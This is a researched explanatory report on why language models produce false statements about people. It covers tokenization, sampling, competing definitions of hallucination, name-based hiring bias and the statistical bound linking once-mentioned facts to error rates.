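# Hallucinations, systematic errors and data errors in generative AI: their causes and their effects on individuals

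## How does a language model come to say something about a person?

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images or sound in response to a request. To produce text, it usually uses a large language model, a program that computes how a text would plausibly continue, based on statistical patterns in an enormous body of writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask them about politicians, neighbours and job applicants, and organisations give them files on individuals to read. Some of their answers are false. A model may invent an unsupported detail, err in the same direction across many cases, or repeat a mistake from its sources.

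Errors in a language model's output often affect someone who has no part in the conversation. The model produces false sentences about people through the same steps as true ones, so this section begins with the ordinary process.

### From text to probabilities

A language model works on numbers. Before any text reaches it, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into pieces called tokens, most of them longer than a letter and shorter than a word, and replaces each with a number. Developers fix the set of possible tokens in advance, usually at several tens of thousands, so the tokenizer has to split long words and many names into parts. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), gives the example of the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen." ("Mia Müller has lied."), which becomes eight tokens: M, ia, Mü, ller, hat,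 gel, ogen and the full stop. None of the eight refers to a woman called Mia Müller. "Mü" can also combine with "he" to form *Mühe* (effort), and "gel" can also begin *gelb* (yellow).

*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) shows that tokenizers treat names differently. Emily can be a single token, for example, while Emilee takes two. Nayeem and Rafiei ran 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register through 12 tokenizers. Fewer than one name in twenty was a single token in any of them, and only 4,052 were single tokens in all 12. Common and short names are more likely to be single tokens, but frequency and length do not fully explain the differences. Among 7,469 fairly common names with clear demographic associations, 47.2% of those associated with non-Hispanic White voters were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of those associated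 with non-Hispanic Black voters. It is harder to establish whether this changes what a model writes about a person. Otherwise similar names led to different internal probabilities for words such as "excellent" or "worried", but Nayeem and Rafiei could not observe how often each name had appeared in training, and they do not claim that the splitting alone is the cause.

The model represents each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers that places tokens with related uses close together ("king" near "queen", for instance). It learns these embeddings, along with billions of other adjustable numbers called parameters, during pretraining on a vast quantity of text that developers collect from sources such as Wikipedia and the web archive Common Crawl. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), an expert report for the European Data Protection Board, describes a training loop in which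 the model receives a stretch of text with the continuation hidden and predicts what follows. A formula called the loss function measures how far the prediction fell from the actual text. An optimisation algorithm then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly. After enough repetitions, the predictions become very good.

What comes out of this loop is a base model, and in mathematical terms a base model is a probability distribution over text. It assigns a probability to every possible string of tokens, which one can write as a product:

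P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe the training task as density estimation, which means bringing the model's distribution as close as possible to that of the training text. They also warn against reading too much into the word-by-word form, since people also produce one word at a time. The training target matters more for statements about people. Pretraining rewards a close match to the text, so it favors true sentences only to the extent that the text contains them.

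A base model continues documents, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Developers train it further on examples of good replies, and then usually on human preferences. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training adjusts the assistant's parameters to favour answers that the second model scores highly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, notes in its orientations on generative AI that developers also use this stage to limit what a system produces in reply to sensitive questions. Two assistants with similar pretraining may therefore differ in whether they answer a question about a private individual. Post-training adjusts the same parameters that pretraining set and does not add a register of people.

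### Composing the answer

When a user asks a question, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a setting known as temperature. Take just two candidate tokens with scores 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 73% and 27%, at 0.5 they are 88% and 12%, and as the temperature falls towards zero the higher-scoring token wins every time. Barberá describes the model as picking the most probable token, which is strictly true only at zero. At ordinary settings the system draws a token at random according to the probabilities; this is sampling. The token then joins the text, the model computes a fresh set of scores with that token in place, and so on to the end of the answer.

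The same question can thus lead to different answers, and in practice this happens even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes an experiment in which one of the Qwen models received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", the American physicist, 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth, May 11, 1918. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses varied because servers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service. A different batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. When the engineers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses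 were identical.

Both birthplaces are correct, so the divergence did no harm here. But it came from a tiny numerical difference at a point where two continuations were almost equally likely, and the procedure doesn't ensure that both are true. For models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different lines of reasoning and affect accuracy.

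A language model uses its parameters to compose each statement about a person, such as Richard Feynman. It has no stored record for each person with fields for birthplace and occupation. HmbBfDI contrasts a model, which produces new output every time, with a database, which returns a stored entry.

Models can, however, reproduce personal information from their training data word for word, as Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), pointed out when opening a public consultation on AI models. A model can do this without storing the passage as a record, because it can assign the passage such high probabilities that it regenerates it token by token. HmbBfDI concluded that a model stores no personal data in the legal sense, partly because extracting training text usually takes a deliberate and costly attack. That conclusion is contested, mainly because models can reproduce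 text word for word. Whether or not it is correct, a model contains no entry for an affected person to look at, and according to HmbBfDI nobody can adjust chosen parameters without risking the model's overall functioning, which complicates later correction.

### What retrieval and supplied documents add

Most assistants can draw on outside text as well as the model's parameters and the user's question. In retrieval, the surrounding system searches the web or a database and places passages that seem relevant in the prompt alongside the question. The model then computes a continuation of the whole prompt. The system also adds documents that the user supplies, such as a résumé or a medical letter, and notes from earlier conversations if the assistant keeps a long-term memory. Nayeem and Rafiei cite research that found that names are among the things chatbots most commonly retain.

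The fetched page adds actual statements about the person to the prompt, which shifts the model's probabilities towards those statements. A reader who can see the source can also check the answer against it. But the model still composes the answer in the same way, so it can drop a qualification or add a detail from its parameters. The page may also be wrong, or about somebody else with the same name.

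Retrieval also lets a model say more about people who are not famous. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) tested the use of agents (models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as web search) to compile information on individuals. The system combined details of a person's career, achievements, online presence and social connections into one continuous account of their life, although its accuracy varied with the category of information. Much of the material came from educational and academic websites, over which the people described have little control.

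### Personal data and profiling

European law defines this material, and its definitions are a reference point even where the law does not apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), defines personal data in Article 4(1) as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a living human being, as opposed to a company. Identification may be direct or indirect, so a name is not necessary. An identification number, location data or a distinctive combination of physical, economic or social characteristics can be enough. HmbBfDI gives the example of a library card that shows only digits. The number is personal data for anyone with access to the library's database.

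The definition does not require the information to be true. If a model produces a wrong birthday for a named woman, the date is still information relating to her. It also doesn't matter much where in the process the information appears. The EDPS says personal data can be processed, sometimes without this being obvious, in the training data, during training, in the inferences a finished model makes, and in the inputs and outputs of the running system. The wording of Article 4 is part of current negotiations over simplifying the EU's digital laws, but the member states agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026.

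Profiling is narrower and covers "any form of automated processing of personal data" that uses the data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person" (Article 4(4)). Examples include evaluating someone's performance at work, finances, health, interests, reliability or movements. A glossary, the University of Cambridge's *GDPR*, shortens this to processing that allows an organisation to predict a person's behaviour, preferences or location. This leaves out evaluation, which matters for language models because their output can evaluate someone without predicting anything. For example, a paragraph that rates an applicant as unreliable is an evaluation, while one that only states where they were born is not. The rating is still profiling when a human takes the final decision, because only the processing has to be automated.

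### Three uses and their risks

Models produce statements about people in three settings, which differ in the material available to the model and in who relies on the result.

Sometimes a user asks an assistant for facts about a named person. The user supplies little more than the name, and unless the assistant searches, everything else has to come from the model's parameters. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong; his birthday is in autumn. Language models answer questions about criminal convictions in the same way, and errors there are more serious than a wrong birthday. The risk in these cases is a false statement, a kind of error that a record somewhere can refute.

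Models also infer traits from limited evidence, and these inferences are harder to check. In a test for *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), models receive three facts that a user has shared and list every claim they can reasonably infer about that user. In a related test, a model writes a personalised reply and then sorts its own claims about the user into four groups: those the facts state, natural one-step inferences, stereotypes drawn from a group or occupation, and fabrications. The difficult distinction is between a natural inference and a stereotype. A claim may be true of most nurses but wrong about a particular nurse, and there may be no document to check it against.

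A model may also summarise or score a person for someone else's decision, such as whom to interview or what salary to offer. It usually works from a file, and it can weigh the facts in that file wrongly even if they are all correct. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews experiments that changed only the applicant's name in hiring prompts. An and colleagues (2024) found that acceptance varied with the race, ethnicity and gender that the name suggested, and also with the wording of the prompt. Nghiem and colleagues (2024), using hundreds of thousands of prompts, found differences in hiring and salary recommendations between applicants with identical qualifications. These were controlled tests, and no real applicant lost a job in them. But they show why an applicant would struggle to notice such an error, because detecting it requires comparing many cases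 and an applicant sees at most one.

In practice these settings overlap. An agent may search for facts about a candidate, infer the candidate's temperament from them and give a recruiter a ranking. If one of those facts is wrong, the recruiter receives the error in the form of a judgement about the candidate. Fluency does not indicate reliability at any of these stages, because the model has learned how such sentences are usually written and can write them just as well when it has no basis for the details.

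## What separates a hallucination from a systematic error and from a data error?

In everyday use, a hallucination is any false statement from an AI system. Researchers mostly use the word more narrowly, but they disagree on its definition, and the disagreement affects the people whom models misdescribe. Suppose a model names a woman's old employer as her current one because it learned from an outdated page. Some researchers would call this a hallucination and others would not, and the two groups would recommend different fixes.

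### Competing definitions

The older definition comes from research on summarisation and translation, where the model always has a source text to work from. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee et al., 2022) defines hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. This definition does not depend on whether the content is true, so a summary that adds a correct fact missing from the article contains a hallucination. So does an answer that reproduces somebody's real phone number from the training data, because the number does not appear in the input. However, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) examined one-sentence news summaries and found that over 90% of the additions with no basis in the article were erroneous.

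This definition poorly fits a chatbot that answers from its parameters, because there is no source text to check the answer against. Kalai and colleagues instead define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, so output is judged against facts about the world. They also mention a common alternative, which defines a hallucination as output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Their mathematical results hold for both definitions only because they assume error-free training data, which cannot be the basis for a false statement. Real training data contains errors, and a plausible false statement that a model repeats from it is a hallucination only under the first definition. Most of the disagreement is about cases where the two definitions give different answers.

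Zhang and colleagues sort hallucinations by what the output conflicts with (summarised in Magnussen and Böhme, *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*). Input-conflicting output departs from what the user asked for or supplied. Context-conflicting output contradicts something the model wrote earlier. *Drowzee* (2024) gives the example of a model switching between two different people during a conversation. Fact-conflicting output contradicts world knowledge or cannot be verified.

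*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead divides hallucinations into two families, factuality and faithfulness. Factuality hallucinations either contradict known facts, such as the claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone, or fabricate new ones, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instruction, the supplied text or the model's own reasoning. One example in the survey is a summary that places the source of the Nile in mountain ranges when the supplied paragraph places it in the Great Lakes region. Under this division, misreading a patient's medical letter is a faithfulness hallucination, and inventing a degree in someone's biography is a factuality hallucination.

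In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to both schemes because they mix up hallucination with factual error. They define a hallucination as output inconsistent with what the model had access to, either in training or in the prompt. In one example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked where the most recent Summer Olympics, as of December 2024, took place. The answer "Tokyo" is wrong, because Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but it is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. "Cape Town" would be a hallucination, since that city has never hosted the Games. In another example, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. Bang and colleagues count the answer "Paris" as a hallucination, even though Paris did host the Games, because it contradicts the document.

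Under Bang and colleagues' definition, a model that repeats a libel it learned from a web forum has not hallucinated, because some of its training data supports the claim. This is an uncomfortable result for the person libelled. For Kalai and colleagues, the same sentence is a hallucination because it is a plausible falsehood. Bang and colleagues' distinction is better for tracing causes because it separates inventing from repeating, but it is harder to apply. Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, and even the HalluLens benchmark has to use Wikipedia as a stand-in.

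Researchers have not settled on any of these definitions. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) use the word broadly enough to include the effects of biased training data, such as Western foods and names appearing in answers to Arabic requests. Researchers also misreport each other's categories. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes HalluLens as covering factual, ethical, logical and temporal hallucinations, although Bang and colleagues built it to exclude factuality.

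For errors about people, the definition of hallucination that works best combines falsity, from Kalai and colleagues, with lack of support, from Bang and colleagues. A hallucination is then a plausible but false statement that a model produces without support in its training data or in the material it was given. A data error is a false output that faithfully reflects data that were wrong, incomplete, outdated or not genuine. A systematic error recurs in the same direction across similar cases, and it becomes systemic when an institution builds it into a procedure.

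The terms "hallucination" and "data error" describe where a single false claim came from. It is a data error if the data support it and a hallucination if they don't. A systematic error is a pattern over many cases, so it can consist of hallucinations or of data errors.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic

Many papers also divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, and the words have changed meaning along the way.

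| Source | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | contradicts the source text | neither supported nor contradicted by the source text; may be true |
| Huang and colleagues, on earlier usage | conflicts with the source text | unverifiable from the source text or from outside knowledge bases |
| Bang and colleagues | inconsistent with the input | inconsistent with the training data |
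| Kalai and colleagues | contradicts the user's prompt | contradicts the training data or external reality |

The same statement can therefore be extrinsic under one definition and intrinsic under another. For example, a summary of a medical letter might say that the patient smokes when the letter does not mention smoking. Ji and colleagues would call this extrinsic, because the letter neither supports nor contradicts it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) follows Bang and colleagues in treating any statement without support in the supplied text as intrinsic, even if it is true. So "extrinsic hallucination rates" from two papers may measure different things.

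### The dispute over the word

Ji and colleagues point out that "hallucination" was at first a positive term in computer vision, where it referred to useful techniques such as filling in the missing detail of a blurred image. In psychology, it means a perception without a stimulus. Šekrst (2026) notes in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* that many consider the word a misnomer for language models, whose false outputs come from probabilistic mechanisms and do not, so far, correspond to any mental state. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), whose subtitle also calls the term a misnomer, collects conflicting published definitions. For instance, one concerns deviation from the training data and another concerns confident answers that contradict the truth.

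The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer the term "bullshit" to "hallucination", using it in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for the truth. In their view, even a model's true statements are true by accident. This is a fair point about fluent text in general, but it doesn't help to sort errors, because it applies equally to an invented criminal conviction and to one copied from a false newspaper report.

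"Confabulation" has more support. Clinicians use it for false accounts that patients with memory loss give without meaning to deceive, but AI researchers use it for different kinds of error. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. The paper's example is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which a model sometimes answered with the right protein variant and sometimes with a wrong one.

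Kim and colleagues use the word for a confident error that survives every rewording of the question. If some rewording brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after people's tendency to answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal, therefore classify the sotorasib error differently. It is a confabulation in one and a semantic illusion in the other, because the right answer sometimes appears.

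### One false sentence with three origins

Since the labels are unreliable, it is more useful to ask how an error arose. It helps to ask whether the answer would change if someone asked again, whether correct and complete data would have prevented the error, and whether the error recurs for similar people.

Tomas V., an invented person, is a warehouse clerk with no criminal record. A model states that he has been convicted of fraud. This false statement could have arisen in at least three ways.

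- **Pure invention.** A user asks for a short biography. Nothing about Tomas exists online, and the model fills the space with a conviction.
- **A whole group treated alike.** A recruiter's system reads his application, which shows a year without work. The model tends to explain such gaps by a prison sentence when the applicant's name suggests that the family comes from a particular country.
- **A false source.** A local news site once printed Tomas's name in place of the actual defendant's. The assistant finds the article and summarises it accurately.

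Tomas sees the same accusation each time.

#### Asking again

Someone can ask the model the same question several times, in fresh conversations, and compare the meaning of the answers rather than their wording. Farquhar and colleagues group answers together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. If the model is purely inventing, it may call Tomas a fraudster in one answer, a burglar in the next and a dentist in the third, much as Kalai and colleagues got three wrong birthdays for one man. An assistant that relies on the news article will repeat the same fraud conviction for as long as it keeps finding the article. The recruiter's system may change the offence each time but keep mentioning prison.

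If a model's answer changes when a question is repeated, that is fairly good evidence that the model invented it, though the model may instead be alternating between two sources that disagree. We can infer much less from an answer that stays the same. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues (2026) asked four small models each question three times. One model answered all three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. How often wrong answers repeat depends heavily on the model. Among the questions that a model never got right, at least two of the three answers agreed in 59–77% of cases for Qwen2.5 7B but in only 16–30% for Dream 7B.

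In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a stricter standard, counting an error as consistent only if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original answer. They suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may cause such errors, but they did not establish this. When one Qwen model was consistently wrong on a question, a larger Llama model consistently gave the same wrong answer in only 9.6% of cases. A false claim that many websites repeat should appear in the answers of several models, so an accusation that appears in only one model's answers is somewhat more likely to be an invention.

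#### Repairing the data

The question about data is whether the false statement would remain if somebody corrected every mistake in the training text and in the documents that the model received. The accusation against Tomas would disappear if the news site corrected its article and no copies of the old version remained. In the recruiter's case, there is nothing in his application to correct.

Kalai and colleagues prove that training on error-free text still leads to errors, for statistical reasons. Models also get facts wrong that they can state correctly elsewhere. *HACK* (2025) found that when a model had the relevant knowledge but still answered incorrectly, 9–43% of the errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

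Incomplete data leads to a data error only when the false claim restates something in the data. A full biography of Tomas in the training data might well have prevented the pure invention too, but if that were enough to make it a data error, nearly every hallucination would be one, since a model with full information about everybody would seldom have to guess. Suppose a court database lists a conviction and omits the successful appeal. A model that reports the conviction repeats an incomplete record, so this is a data error. If the model reports a conviction when there is no record at all, the claim is a hallucination.

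Magnussen and Böhme similarly expect an ideal model to pass on information without altering it, but do not assume it will recognise a mistake if it has never seen the correct version. When an assistant cites its sources, anyone can open the cited page to check whether the assistant altered the information. For a claim that comes from the model's parameters, a web search is the nearest substitute, and finding nothing is only weak evidence that the model made the claim up.

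#### Comparing people

To find a systematic error, someone has to test the same application with many other names, as in the hiring experiments. Tomas could try this on a public chatbot, but not on a recruiter's private system. If the prison sentence appears for Tomas and others with names like his, but not for the rest, the error is systematic. If it is pure invention, a test of many private individuals would produce various false jobs, birthplaces and convictions, with no group faring worse than another. The misprinted article affects only Tomas, unless the site often makes such mistakes.

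"People of the same kind" can be people with very common names, people who appear on only a few web pages or people with gaps in their employment, as well as members of an ethnic group. Recurrence across people is easily confused with repetition for one person. If a model generates the same false conviction for Tomas fifteen times, the error is stable but may still be specific to him.

### Where the categories overlap

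Real cases are rarely as easy to classify as the three versions of Tomas's story. In the recruiter's case, nothing in his application supports the prison sentence, so it is a hallucination as well as part of a systematic error. The data may also be partly to blame. If most of the training text that mentions people from that country is crime reports, the model can learn a false association from articles that are all true. Correcting individual articles would not help, because the problem is which articles were selected. Lamba and colleagues let their categories of data, training and inference overlap, and point out that skewed data can combine with the way a model samples its answers.

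Mistaken identity is also hard to classify. Magnussen and Böhme list it among the causes of false personal data other than hallucination. Suppose a different Tomas V. did commit fraud, and a model combines the two people into one biography. Each source is accurate, but the biography is false. No source supports the claim that the warehouse clerk committed fraud, so this entity conflation is a hallucination by the definitions above. It can also be systematic, since it mostly affects people who share a name with somebody else.

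Contradictory training data also make the distinction harder to draw. Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, but they note that conflicting passages can also lead a model to produce a statement that matches none of them. If a court fined Tomas according to one page and acquitted him according to another, a model that reported a prison sentence would have invented it, although faulty data triggered the error.

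### Why the cause decides the remedy

Bang and colleagues observe that a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, though this does not improve its knowledge, while retrieval can supply missing facts. Either would probably help with the purely invented conviction, but neither helps much with the misprinted article. The model has a source for that claim, so it has little reason to decline, and the false article reached the answer through retrieval. Fixing this error requires correcting the article and any copies, or stopping the assistant from using them.

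Even errors without a false source differ in how easily they can be corrected. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two small models, using trivia and other short factual questions. Seven of the methods relied on signs of uncertainty. Of the errors they flagged, these seven corrected about 30% of those that some rewording of the question could fix, but only about 4% of those that no rewording could fix. Methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the errors that no rewording could fix. These percentages may not carry over to current assistants, but rewording the question takes little effort and is still worth trying before adding documents. In the audit of 91 papers, most of those that concluded that a model needed outside knowledge had never tried rewording the question.

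Fixing a systematic error requires changing the model, its instructions or the way an organisation uses it, then repeating the comparison across many people. Deleting the prison sentence from Tomas's file corrects his record but leaves every other applicant with a similar name at risk of the same error. If the recruiter instructs the system to treat employment gaps as possible prison terms, the error is systemic, and a more capable model would not fix it because it would follow those instructions more reliably.

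## Why does a model trained on true text still produce falsehoods?

Even a model trained only on true text will generally produce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues proved this in a September 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The new title reflects the paper's other theme, scoring that rewards guessing, but both versions give the same bounds on pretraining errors, with the same constants.

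In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which he completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2001 as "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". All three gave wrong titles. GPT-4o also gave the year as 2002, DeepSeek gave Harvard and 2005, and Llama gave MIT and 2007. Each title would suit a researcher in his field. A model can learn from other people's dissertations what machine learning titles look like, but no pattern connects a particular title to a particular person.

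### From writing statements to sorting them

The proof compares writing with a simpler task, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem. A classifier has to label statements as valid (+) or invalid (−). Half of the statements come from the true training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. After enough examples, the classifier can reject "Greatings. How kan eye help?" because spelling follows rules. But if the examples don't include Colin Merivale's birthday, the classifier can't tell "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" from the same sentence with the right date.

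A language model's probabilities can be used to sort statements into valid and invalid, even though pretraining does not teach the model to do this. The model assigns a probability to every text, so one can label every text above a chosen cut-off valid and the rest invalid. Kalai and colleagues set the cut-off at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Each falsehood would have this probability if the model spread its entire output evenly over them. With 364 falsehoods, the cut-off is about 0.27%.

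For any model and any error-free training text, the following bound then holds:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the model's error rate, the probability that a text it generates is false.
- **err_iiv** is the share of the half-and-half pile that the model's probabilities mislabel.
- **|V|** and **|E|** are the numbers of valid and false texts among all plausible ones.
- **δ** (delta) is the difference between two shares: the share of the model's own output that lies above the cut-off, and the share of the training text that does.

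The factor of 2 comes from how much each falsehood counts in the two tasks. The model generates any falsehood above the cut-off with a probability of more than 1/|E|. In the sorting task, the same falsehood is a mistake with a weight of 1/(2|E|), because falsehoods make up half the pile and are all equally likely. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of generating falsehoods as to its error rate in sorting.

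True statements below the cut-off are the other kind of sorting mistake. Suppose they make up 30% of the training text. If δ is small, about 30% of the model's output also lies below the cut-off. The model gives each of those true statements a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of its output. When falsehoods far outnumber truths, |V|/|E| is close to zero, so nearly all of that 30% must be false.

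In the smallest case, a model has to state one person's birthday and has no information about it, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so every date is classified as invalid. That is correct for the 364 wrong dates but incorrect for the true one, which makes up half the examples, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.73%, almost exactly the actual error rate of 364/365.

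### Calibration

If the model puts all its probability on 3 July and that date is wrong, its answers are false every time, yet the bound falls to zero because δ is now 1. The bound is therefore informative only about models with a small δ, and applying the argument to real models requires a reason to expect their δ to be small.

The reason is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the answers it makes 30% probable are right about 30% of the time. A small δ is a weaker requirement than calibration because it involves only one cut-off. It also requires little knowledge, since the model that gave every date the same probability had a δ of zero.

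Pretraining minimises a loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability that the model assigns to text x. Imagine a dial that multiplies the probability of every text above the cut-off by a factor s and then rescales all probabilities so that they still add up to 1. If p̂(T) is the share of the model's output above the cut-off and p(T) is the corresponding share of the training text, turning the dial changes the loss by

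−p(T) · ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1) · p̂(T))

At s = 1, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this expression is p̂(T) − p(T), and δ is the absolute value of that slope. If texts above the cut-off make up 70% of the training text but only 60% of the model's output, a slight increase in s lowers the loss. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, so a large gap should not persist if the model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment.

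OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this expectation. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. An auditor can estimate δ by comparing how often training samples and generated samples exceed the cut-off. The bound also implies that a model that has stopped inventing unlearnable facts must be poorly calibrated in this sense, an odd consequence that Kalai and colleagues accept.

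### Facts that appear only once

How large err_iiv is depends on the subject. For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues can say more. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and that "I don't know" also counts as valid. A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

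err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

A method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed explains why facts in the training text can predict errors. Suppose somebody reads 100 million notices that each give a person's birthday, and 20 million of them concern people who appear in no other notice. Any of those 20 million would have introduced a new person if it had come last. The next notice therefore has about a 20% chance of introducing one too.

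Training cannot depend on these new people's birthdays, because they are absent from the data. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, therefore treats the birthdays as if they were assigned at random after training. Whatever labels the model's probabilities imply for these people will then be wrong half the time on average, and multiplying by the factor of 2 turns this half into the full share of new people.

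The guaranteed errors therefore concern people missing from the training text. The singletons only serve to estimate how often questions about such people come up, so the bound would still apply to a model that memorised every singleton perfectly. A real model may also forget facts it saw once, which would add errors.

With 364 wrong dates per person, the correction 2/|E| is about 0.5 percentage points, compared with a singleton rate of 20%. The other correction allows for chance variation in the sample and depends heavily on N.

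| Training examples (N) | Correction for chance | Lower bound on the error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

With 100 million examples, the model's error rate on birthdays is at least about 18% minus δ. With 10,000, the correction is far larger than the singleton rate, so the formula rules out no error rate. The lower bound rises above zero only at roughly 330,000 examples. Small data sets are no safer, since a model trained on 10,000 notices has probably missed just as many people, but the formula cannot guarantee this with 99% certainty.

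Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes close to this minimum. It memorises every answer in the training text. For people whose dates are not in that text, it gives a random date as often as the training text would have given one, and otherwise abstains. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1%, so the true minimum for a perfectly calibrated model is between 18% and about 20.1%.

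#### Private individuals

Albert Einstein's birthday and the capitals of countries appear in many texts, and models seldom get them wrong. An ordinary person's dates may appear in only one obituary, and the minutes of town meetings record facts that nobody repeats elsewhere. The singleton rate understates how common people mentioned only once are, because it counts mentions rather than people. If 20 million notices concern people with one mention each and another 80 million concern 4 million better-known people, the singleton rate is 20%, but five out of six people in the data are singletons. Many other people, such as Tomas V., the invented clerk from the previous section, do not appear in the data at all.

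The theorem applies better to birthdays than to accusations, however. Whether a man has a criminal record is a yes-or-no question with only one wrong answer, so the term 2/|E| equals 2. This is more than any singleton rate, which makes the bound useless. Many other facts about people are not arbitrary. A name is some evidence of age and nationality, so a model can do better than chance for most people but still be wrong about those who do not fit the pattern.

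A low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy either. Researchers list their publications on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers, so references should have a low singleton rate. Yet invented references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

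#### An experimental test

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how records that appear only once in the training data affect hallucination, using models small enough to control completely. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on sets of 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. By changing how often records were repeated, they raised the share that appeared only once from 0 to 100%. The share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly, from about 0 to about 50%.

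This is only half as steep as the bound would require for a perfectly calibrated model. But miscalibration rose along with the share of one-off records, and the minimum error rate set by the bound falls as miscalibration rises. The result therefore supports the predicted direction but does not confirm an exact figure. Miao and Kearns treat the formula as a guide because the size of the effect varied considerably between models and data sets.

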